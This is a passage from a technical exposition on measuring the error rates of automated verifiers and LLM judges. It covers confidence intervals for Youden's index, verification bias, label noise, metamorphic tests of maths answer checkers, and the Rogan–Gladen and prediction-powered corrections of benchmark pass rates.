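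Some outputs may fall outside all four categories. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, points out that a checker can crash or time out without giving a verdict. If the developer counts these cases as rejections, a checker that crashes on every input gets the best possible false-positive rate, zero. It is better to count crashes and timeouts separately.

Suppose the sample has 100 correct and 400 wrong outputs, and verifier A accepts 90 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The estimates are T = 0.90, F = 0.10 and J = 0.80. With n₁ correct and n₀ wrong outputs, the variance of the estimated J is

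T(1 − T)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀.

For A, the variance is 0.0009 + 0.000225 = 0.001125. The standard error is its square root, 0.034, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.07, or 0.73 to 0.87. Four fifths of the variance comes from the correct outputs, because there are only 100 of them.

This simple interval is unreliable when a sample is small or a rate is close to 0 or 1. Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, calculates a Wilson interval for each rate, which behaves better near the extremes, and combines the two into an interval for J. For A, this gives 0.72 to 0.85. In Shan's simulations with 20 sick and 20 healthy patients and a true J of 0.9, a standard bootstrap interval almost never contained the true value. Shan's interval contained it more than 99% of the time, but was about 0.29 wide.

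If the verifier gives scores, the developer can repeat the count at every threshold and plot the points as an ROC curve. The bottom-left corner is again the hardest part to estimate. With the three-grade judge and these 500 outputs, the curve to the left of B would be estimated from only about four wrong outputs.

### Why a low false-positive rate is expensive to establish

Suppose verifier B marks the same 500 outputs and accepts 50 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Its estimated F is 1%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.5%. Even if we knew T was exactly 50%, B's likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 180, and its precision on our generator anywhere from 83% to 98%. A developer who needs 90% precision, which requires a likelihood ratio of 36, could not tell from these data whether B is good enough.

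This uncertainty barely affects J, which falls only from 0.497 to 0.475 as F goes from 0.3% to 2.5%. About 99% of the variance in B's estimated J comes from T, while about 96% of the variance in the logarithm of B's likelihood ratio comes from F. The best way to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and wrong outputs therefore depends on which quantity the developer wants to estimate. The most precise estimate of B's J comes from labelling about five correct outputs for every wrong one, whereas the likelihood ratio needs about ten wrong outputs for every correct one.

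Developers can choose such a split when they have a large pool of outputs with known labels and running the verifier is the main expense. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest estimating rough error rates from a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong outputs, then splitting the remaining labels unevenly. Their split minimises the uncertainty of a corrected benchmark score, but a pilot is useful for other targets too. However, ten wrong outputs are too few to estimate an F of 1%, even roughly.

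The relative uncertainty in a small F depends on how many false acceptances the developer observes. To estimate an F of 1% to within a quarter of its value, a developer needs about 60 false acceptances, which requires about 6,000 wrong outputs.

Showing only that F is below some limit takes fewer labels. If the verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, the upper 95% bound on F is about 3/n, because a verifier with F = 3/n would have only a 5% chance of accepting none. With 400 wrong outputs, the bound is 0.75%. Showing that F is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong outputs, all rejected. Our generator would have to produce 3,750 outputs to yield that many wrong ones, and someone would have to label all 3,750.

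### Labelling only the accepted outputs

Labelling only the outputs that the verifier accepts gives its precision but neither T nor F, because the number of correct outputs among the rejected ones remains unknown. Developers are often tempted to do this because only the accepted outputs get used.

If the developer needs only precision, labelling only the accepted outputs is efficient. B accepts 108 of 1,000 outputs from our generator. Labelling those 108 would show that 100 are correct, which puts B's precision between about 86% and 96%. This range is narrower than the one from labelling 500 outputs at random, but the estimate applies only to this generator on these questions.

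Similarly, labelling only rejected outputs does not give the false-negative rate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. The checker's false-negative rate could be much lower or higher than 38.5%, depending on how many correct answers it accepted.

Doctors usually order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, for patients who test positive, but for few of those who test negative. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this bias in 54% of them.

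Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. If we count only the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. But the 5 cases came from a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so there were probably about 50 cases among all 400. Begg and Greenes's correction scales up both groups in this way, and gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

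The same arithmetic applies to verifiers. Suppose a developer labels all 260 outputs that A accepts and a random 74 of the 740 it rejects, and finds that 2 of the 74 are correct. The raw counts give T = 99%, F = 53% and J = 0.46. Counting each labelled rejection ten times gives the true values of 90%, 10% and 0.80.

The corrected estimate can vary a lot by chance when the labelled rejections include very few correct outputs. If none of the 74 labelled rejections had been correct, the estimate of T would have been 100%, and if four had been, it would have been 82%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive examination, mostly those with high test scores. The corrected AUROC was right on average, at about 0.75, but in individual simulations it mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. Labelling more rejections, chosen at random, reduces this variation.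 If the developer instead labels the rejections that users complained about, the scaling is no longer valid.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) is a good example of labelling both accepted and rejected outputs. Its verifiers are programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. An author with graduate training in the field judged 177 outputs of the trained models, 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. The audit traced no mistake to a faulty program. By the 3/n rule, faulty programs could still be responsible for up to about 3% of acceptances.

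The accepted and rejected outputs also need to be labelled to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A developer would risk the same error by having experts read the accepted answers but only quickly comparing the rejected ones with the answer key.

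### Choosing the threshold on the same data

If a developer tries every threshold on a calibration set and reports the highest J, that figure will usually overstate the true J at the chosen threshold. Each estimate contains sampling error, and the highest estimate tends to be one that the error has pushed upward.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect with real data on 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the cut-off with the highest J in each sample. In the full data, the best cut-off was 8.

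| People in sample | Range of cut-offs chosen | Sensitivity overstated by | J overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points | 0.012 |

When every sample used the cut-off of 8, the estimates were correct on average, even in samples of 100 people. A sample of that size contained only about ten people with depression, so the size of the rarer group limits the estimate.

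The chosen thresholds are unstable in published research too. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* describes a review of another depression questionnaire in which 27 studies reported 17 different best cut-offs, ranging from 7 to 27. Such variation can be mistaken for real differences between patient groups, or between generators, when it is mostly noise.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the calibration set and measure T and F on the rest. A developer with few labels can instead use the bootstrap, as long as they choose the threshold again in each resample. Levis and colleagues also advise researchers to report the results at every threshold, so that readers can use one they chose beforehand.

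### Several answers to one question

The variance formula assumes that outputs are independent, but answers to the same question are not, because the generator may repeat a mistake and the verifier may respond to it the same way each time. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question.

The formula for correlated judges also applies here, with answers to one question in place of judges. If the 400 wrong outputs were eight answers to each of 50 questions, with a correlation of 0.53, they would provide only as much information as 400/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 85, independent outputs. Four acceptances would then be compatible with an F of roughly 6%, and at that F, B's precision would fall to about 67%.

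One remedy is to label only one answer per question, which gives the narrowest interval for the pooled rates for a fixed number of labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) does this in a study of judges. But pooled rates can hide large differences between questions, and measuring those differences requires labelling several answers to each. Iyengar, for example, typically labels 8 to 64 per question. A developer who does this should calculate intervals by resampling whole questions, so that all the answers to a question stay together.

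### When the labels are wrong

If the labels contain errors, the estimated T and F describe how often the verifier agrees with the labeller. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes this from how often the verifier is right. Suppose human reviewers mislabel 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the verifier. Out of 1,000 outputs from our generator, they label 230 as correct, but 40 of those are wrong.

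| | True value | Estimate with 5% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| A: true-positive rate | 90% | 76% |
| A: false-positive rate | 10% | 11% |
| A: Youden's index | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B: true-positive rate | 50% | 41% |
| B: false-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| B: likelihood ratio | 50 | 25 |

The label errors halve B's apparent likelihood ratio. Most of the error in T comes from the 40 wrong outputs labelled correct, because wrong outputs are much more common than correct ones.

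If we know the reviewers' error rates, we can recover the true counts by solving two equations. In this example, A accepts 175 outputs labelled correct and 85 labelled wrong. Let a be the number of accepted outputs that are really correct and b the number that are really wrong. Then 0.95a + 0.05b = 175 and 0.05a + 0.95b = 85, which gives a = 180 and b = 80.

This works only if the reviewers and the verifier make unrelated mistakes. If a plausible but wrong proof fools both, the reviewers label it correct and the verifier's false acceptance is counted as correct. Having a second expert recheck only the cases where label and verdict differ does not solve this, because it corrects only labels that count against the verifier and misses the shared mistakes. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the cases where label and verdict agree.

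### Where trusted labels come from

For code, the labels usually come from a larger set of tests that the generator and the verifier never use. These tests have faults, as we saw with MBPP, and reference answers have errors too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that wrong references affect 11% of HumanEval's solutions. In another study it covers, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison failed.

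Human review works for almost any task but is slow. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of research papers, starting with whether each was correct. The ratings took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per item. At that speed, 500 labels would take 79 hours, and the 3,750 needed to show that F is below 0.1% would take nearly 600. The time per item could range from one minute for a short calculation to much more than nine for a long proof.

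Formal proof checking comes closest to certainty. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows its rules. But it checks the proof of a formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original question. An audit described in *Checking the Checkers* flagged possible faults 4,833 times in five benchmarks of formal mathematics, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In another study, a program translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. When it accepted an answer, it was right 84.5% of the time, which is too low for labelling the outputs used to test a verifier whose own precision is 93%.

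### Rewriting a correct answer

Some labels for answer checkers don't require a reviewer. Xin rewrites a reference answer in an equivalent form and gives both versions to the checker. The rewritten answer is correct by construction, so rejecting it is a false negative. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*.

Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers, most from maths datasets and 2,000 of them synthetic. The audit covered four checkers. Two were configurations of the Math-Verify library, one set to read LaTeX (the notation for typesetting mathematics) and the other plain expressions. The third tidies both answers and compares them as text. The fourth, a "cascade", compares the text, then the numerical values, and finally the algebra, using the SymPy library.

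The table shows the share of equivalent answers that each checker rejected. Brackets mark forms outside a checker's stated scope, and Xin does not count rejections of these forms as errors.

| Rewritten form | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | Text comparison | SymPy cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces or punctuation | 37% | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| Math-mode markers | 0% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
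| Fractions and decimals | 0% | 19% | 25% | 0% |
| Bracket formatting | 19% | (87%) | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root notation | 0% | (31%) | 35% | 0% |
| Sets and intervals | 38% | (98%) | (100%) | no verdict |
| Unreduced fractions | 0% | (100%) | (100%) | no verdict |
| All forms it claims to handle | 20% | 46% | 5% | 0% |

Most of the errors have trivial causes. Both Math-Verify configurations accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject the same fraction when a full stop follows it. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the errors in the LaTeX configuration, although earlier accounts had attributed them to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers. A training program that gives no reward without a verdict would treat these answers as rejected.

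The tests are easy to run on many answers, so the intervals can be narrow. For spaces and punctuation, each rate is estimated from 15,704 rewritten answers and is accurate to within about one percentage point. In one category no checker rejected any of the 573 rewritten answers, and Xin reports an upper limit of 0.7% for the rejection rate rather than zero.

A real generator does not use all these forms equally often, so these figures are not its false-negative rate. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to weight each figure by how often the generator's correct answers take that form. If 10% of those answers had stray spaces or punctuation like Xin's, T would fall by about 3.7 points for the LaTeX configuration. The audit also misses correct answers that differ from the reference in ways nobody thought to test.

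Xin also changed right answers into wrong ones, so that any acceptance was certain to be a false positive. These tests revealed the cascade's off-by-one fault, mentioned earlier. The cascade allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference answer is at least 10,000. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers, but that figure depends entirely on how many of the reference answers were large. A real generator may seldom be off by exactly one, so tests like this can find faults in a checker but cannot replace an estimate of F from the generator's own mistakes.

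### Estimating without labels

Statisticians can estimate the error rates of imperfect tests from how often the tests agree, even if nobody knows the true labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a method that Hui and Walter published in 1980, which needs two tests and two populations with different rates of disease. For verifiers, the populations could be an easy and a hard set of questions. In each set, the developer counts how often both verifiers accept, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. These six counts are enough to solve for six unknowns: T and F for each verifier, and the base accuracy on each set.

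The method assumes that each verifier has the same T and F on both sets and that the verifiers' errors are independent. The first assumption is doubtful here, since judges' error rates often change with difficulty, and the two sets differ in base accuracy because one is harder.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method needs only one set of questions but at least three verifiers. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it, the method estimates the base accuracy and each verifier's error rates from the verdicts, and it also assumes independent errors. A program can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth and estimating every verifier's T and F against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

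Shared errors break these methods, as they can break Weaver, because the methods count agreement between verdicts as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a developer calls verifier A three times on each output and A always repeats its first verdict. All three verdicts agree on every output, so the method estimates that A's error rates are zero, its J is 1 and the generator's base accuracy is 26%. The true J is 0.80 and the true base accuracy is 20%.

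Zhang and Martinez had seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times each under three different prompts, and compared the resulting estimates with human labels. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In all 42 settings, a statistical model that assumed independence overestimated J, and its 95% interval for F missed the value from the human labels.

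They then added one parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. On the balanced data, the intervals for F and the base accuracy now contained the true value 90% of the time. This version needs at least five verdicts per output to work reliably, and it cannot work for a test suite, whose verdicts never vary. It also recovered the true labels much less accurately for judges with a low J, which are the ones a developer has most reason to doubt.

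With several different models, there may be no single correlation to estimate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if errors can be related in any way, the verdicts are compatible with every base accuracy from 0% to 100%. Verdicts unrelated to correctness could show exactly the same agreement. Narrowing this range requires outside information, such as a minimum T and a maximum F from labelled data.

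Agreement also does not determine the sign of J. The same pattern of verdicts could come from a panel of good judges or, with "correct" and "wrong" swapped throughout, from a panel of judges who are usually mistaken. Label-free methods therefore have to assume that J is positive, which a developer needs to check before using a verifier for training. Zhang and Martinez prove that adding true labels for a random subset of outputs removes the need for this assumption.

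## Correcting a measured pass rate for verifier error

Many benchmarks use a verifier to mark a model's answers and report the share it accepts. This acceptance rate s, usually called the *pass rate* in this setting, can be far from the model's real accuracy. Our generator is right 20% of the time, but its pass rate is 26% with verifier A and 10.8% with verifier B. Anyone who knows T and F can calculate the accuracy from the pass rate. But T and F are only estimates, and a low J magnifies the effect of their errors on the calculated accuracy.

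### How verifier errors distort a pass rate

Each correct answer that takes the place of a wrong one raises the chance of acceptance from F to T, a rise of J. The pass rate is therefore

s = F + Jπ.

This is a straight line that runs from F, for a model that is never right, to T, for one that is always right.

| True accuracy | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with A | 10% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 90% |
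| Pass rate with B | 1% | 11% | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The measured pass rate equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is F/(1 − J), which is 50% for verifier A and 2% for verifier B. Verifier A therefore overstates the accuracy of models below 50% and understates it for models above 50%, while verifier B understates the accuracy of almost every model.

If T and F are the same for two models, the difference between their measured pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J. For example, if one model is right 20% of the time and another 30%, their pass rates differ by 8 points with A and by 4.9 points with B.

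### Working back to the true accuracy

Solving the equation for π gives

π = (s − F) / J.

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For A, it gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20, and for B, (0.108 − 0.01)/0.49 = 0.20. The corrected reward in the section on training is the same formula applied to a single verdict.

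The estimator assumes that T is greater than F, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If T equals F, every model has the same measured pass rate.

Suppose A's false-positive rate on a new set of questions is really 15%, but we still assume 10%. The pass rate is then 30%, and the formula turns it into (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80 = 25%, which is five points too high. Now take a weak verifier with T = 0.6 and F = 0.3, so that J is 0.3. If its F is really 35%, the pass rate is 40% and the corrected figure is 33%, which is 13 points too high. In general, the corrected figure is off by

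[(1 − π) × (error in F) + π × (error in T)] / J,

where each error is the real rate minus the assumed one. For our generator, an error in F does four times as much damage as an equal error in T.

Dividing by J also multiplies the standard error by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². So, other things being equal, a verifier with a J of 0.4 needs four times as much data as one with a J of 0.8 to give an equally precise estimate.

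### An interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty

A corrected pass rate is uncertain because the verifier marked a limited number of outputs and because T and F come from a limited number of labels. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues combine the two. If the verifier marks n unlabelled outputs, and the calibration set has n₁ correct and n₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected figure is about

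[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/n₀ + π² T(1 − T)/n₁] / J².

Suppose A marks 1,000 outputs from our generator, and we estimated T and F from the 100 correct and 400 wrong outputs of the last section. The standard error of the corrected pass rate is 2.4 percentage points. About half of the variance comes from the 1,000 outputs, 39% from the uncertainty in F and 10% from the uncertainty in T. For small samples, Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. Here it runs from 15% to 25%. The usual interval around the raw pass rate runs from 23% to 29%, which excludes the true value of 20%.

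Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, using 1,000 marked outputs and 200 labels. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracies where the bias was close to zero. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy.

They also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels. When both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

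n₀ / n₁ ≈ (1/s − 1) × √(F / (1 − T)).

More labels should go to wrong outputs when the pass rate is low or when false positives are the more common error. For A, the rule gives 2.8 wrong outputs per correct one. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 4, but the difference hardly affects the interval. B misses half of the correct answers, so estimating its T takes more labels. The rule gives 1.2 wrong outputs per correct one, and the exact optimum is 0.8. With 500 labels, this optimal split would make the calibration part of B's standard error 25% smaller than a random sample would.

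Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether accuracy exceeds some level. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this by adjusting the threshold that the measured pass rate must exceed. For example, to show that our generator is right more than 15% of the time, we first calculate the pass rate that A would give a model with exactly 15% accuracy, which is 22%. The measured pass rate must exceed 22% by enough to rule out chance. With the sample sizes above, it must reach about 24% if we know T and F exactly and about 25% if we have estimated them. The paper calls the loss from estimating them the "oracle gap" and finds that it can be large.

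### Whether the verifier was worth using

A labelled sample can also give an estimate of accuracy without the verifier. If the 500 labelled outputs are a random sample, the 100 correct ones give an estimated accuracy of 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. The corrected pass rate was less precise, at plus or minus 4.7 points, even though it used the same labels and 1,000 more outputs.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected figure is better than an estimate from the labels alone, assuming that the verifier can mark an unlimited number of outputs. If T equals 1 − F, as it does for A, J must be above 0.71, and the model's accuracy must not be too close to 0% or 100%. For A, the accuracy must be between 17% and 83%, and our generator's is only just within that range. With B, the corrected figure is never better than the labels alone on this generator.

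Real judges often fail this test. Lee and colleagues tested seven on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. An output counts as "correct" here if people preferred it, so the pass rate is a win rate. None of the seven judges was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

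### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to estimate T and F, and ignores what they say directly about the model's accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the labelled average and uses the verifier to adjust it. In its more flexible form, PPI++, the estimate is

(share correct in the labelled sample) + λ × (pass rate on the other outputs − pass rate in the labelled sample).

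Suppose, by chance, 22% of our 500 labelled outputs are correct. Verifier A accepts 27.6% of them but only 26% of the other 1,000, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly too favourable. With λ = 0.44, the estimate becomes 22 + 0.44 × (26 − 27.6) = 21.3%.

Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is π(1 − π)J / [s(1 − s)] multiplied by the unlabelled share of the outputs. The numerator is the covariance between being correct and being accepted, which also determined the gain from rejection sampling. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, so it is unstable when J is close to zero.

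The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for our generator with 500 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled outputs.

| Method | A (J = 0.80) | B (J = 0.49) | Weak verifier (J = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ±3.5 | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.7 | ±5.8 | ±16.8 |
| PPI | ±3.8 | ±3.4 | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 | ±3.0 | ±3.4 |

With verifier A, PPI++ makes the 500 labels as informative as about 775. With the weak verifier, it barely improves on using the labels alone.

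Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the verifier is perfect. For verdicts of "correct" or "wrong", PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve with the same data.

In their simulations, each dataset had 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had labels. When the judge was right about 60% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones (J = 0.2), the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased. A sample that small may include only about three correct outputs, far too few to estimate T.

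Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a tenth of each set. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. An ordinary interval computed from the 41 to 49 human-labelled votes alone is 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. Their estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

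PPI requires labelled outputs from the same model and questions that it is used to measure. Suppose we calibrate A on a model that is right half the time and then use it to measure our generator. A's pass rate on the first model is also 50%, so ordinary PPI estimates zero bias and leaves our generator's estimated pass rate at 26%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 20%, because it requires only that T and F be the same for both models. This is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the labelled and unlabelled outputs differ in base accuracy.

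Fiedler shows that no choice of λ avoids this trade-off. Using one model's labels to correct another model's pass rate requires λ = 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For A, this raises λ from 0.44 to 1.25. Reusing labels therefore makes the estimate sensitive to a low J again.

### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Reusing one calibration set is tempting when a developer has already labelled an old model's answers and wants to know whether a new model is better. If both corrections use the same T and F, F cancels and the corrected difference is

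(s₁ − s₂) / J.

Dividing by a positive J cannot change the sign of the difference between two models' pass rates. If the judge's errors put the wrong model ahead in the raw pass rates, applying the same correction to both models keeps it ahead and widens the gap.

Fiedler found this with real judges evaluating answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. A third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the shared correction used only Qwen's labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The last two columns use labels for both models.

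| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

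Gemma 3 was better than Qwen in biology, but both judges scored it well below Qwen. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction widened Gemma's raw deficit from 13 points to 33 (95% interval −49 to −19), which a reader would have taken as strong evidence that Qwen was better.

Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap. Because J was so low, it relied mainly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger than on the rest.

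Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a shared correction. J should be reasonably high for both models, and the difference between their J values should be small, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In biology, the difference for Mistral Large was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so the shared correction would have clearly failed the second check.

The check can also miss serious problems. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still placed Gemma behind with high confidence when the models were almost tied. One reason is that T and F can rise together without changing J. If both were five points higher on the new model, A's J would still be 0.80, but the corrected accuracy would be about six points too high.

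Something close to this happened on the engineering questions. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in F did not. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 21 points, when the true lead was about one point. Comparing T and F separately would have revealed the problem without extra labels.

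Either check requires labels for both models, which removes most of the saving from sharing calibration. Fiedler suggests that developers can share it in later evaluations once they have shown that a judge treats a given set of models alike. But the judge could treat a new model differently, especially a stronger one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

A preregistered study of judges for AI agents suggests that the Rogan–Gladen correction often makes comparisons less accurate when a judge is calibrated on one agent and used on another. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the correction raised the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In 58% of the 180 comparisons, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one.

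### When the uncorrected figure is safer

If the only available error rates come from another model, comparing raw pass rates is usually safer. A shared correction cannot improve the ranking when T and F are the same for both models, because the raw pass rates already rank them correctly, apart from sampling error. If T and F differ, a shared correction can make the estimated gap much less accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected difference eventually had a larger bias and less reliable intervals than the raw difference.

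Correcting each model's score with its own labels can help, but only if there are enough labels. Lee and colleagues tested how often each method ranked six Chatbot Arena models in exactly the right order.

| Judge | Share of votes with labels | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

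GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, so with few labels the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. With more labels, the corrected ranking was more accurate than the raw one. The raw ranking also got worse in that test, probably because fewer votes remained for the judge to mark.

The same trade-off applies to a single model. As Fiedler notes, Greiner showed in 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. If a model is right 45% of the time, A gives it a pass rate of 46%, only one point too high. With 1,000 marked outputs and 500 labels, the typical error is 1.9 points for the raw figure and 2.6 for the corrected one. For our generator, whose raw figure is six points too high, the corrected figure is clearly better with 500 labels. With 50 labels, the typical errors are 6.2 points raw and 5.6 corrected,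 so the correction makes little difference.

A corrected rate below zero or above one is a sign that there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were really in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper reports the raw rates as its main result.

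If the labels are a random sample of the outputs being measured, PPI++ is usually better than both the raw pass rate and the Rogan–Gladen figure. The plain average of the labels is a sound fallback.

### What the correction cannot repair

No formula can recover information missing from the verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge used to detect defects in conversations with a transaction agent. The judge flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for that batch is zero or negative under any error rates we assume for the judge, provided it is better than chance.

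Differences between questions are harmless if the labelled and unlabelled outputs contain the same mix of questions, because the pooled T and F then describe both sets. If the mix changes, the correction can be wrong. Suppose A's T rises to 99% on a set of easy questions, and a model gets 95% of them right. The pass rate is 94.6%, and correcting it with the usual T and F gives an accuracy of 106%.

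*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a study of judges' accuracy. The researchers measured error rates on a full dataset and used them to correct scores that came mostly from easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. More labels would not have helped, because the error rates were measured on a different mix of questions. A smaller mismatch is more dangerous because the wrong score looks plausible.

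Lee and colleagues suggest estimating T and F separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long responses, correcting the pass rate within each group and then combining the results. This still works when the mix of groups changes, as long as T and F stay the same within each group, but every group needs its own labels.

The correction also applies only to averages. We can use it to estimate that about 200 of our generator's 1,000 answers are correct, but not to identify which 80 of the 260 answers A accepted are wrong.

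## Which verifier statistics to report

Correcting a pass rate or forecasting the accuracy of selected answers requires the verifier's T and F. Published papers often report accuracy, F1, kappa or AUROC instead, and which of two verifiers looks better can depend on which of these metrics is used.

### Eight statistics for the same two verifiers

A verifier's *accuracy* is the share of its verdicts that are right. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and T, or 2 × precision × T / (precision + T). *Balanced accuracy* is the average of T and 1 − F. *Cohen's kappa* is the difference between the rate at which verdicts match labels and the rate expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the largest value that difference could take. The Matthews correlation is the correlation between "correct" and "accepted".

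The table compares verifiers A and B on our generator and on a weaker one that is right 5% of the time. Each verifier has the same T and F on both generators.

| | A, 20% correct | B, 20% correct | A, 5% correct | B, 5% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 90% | 97% |
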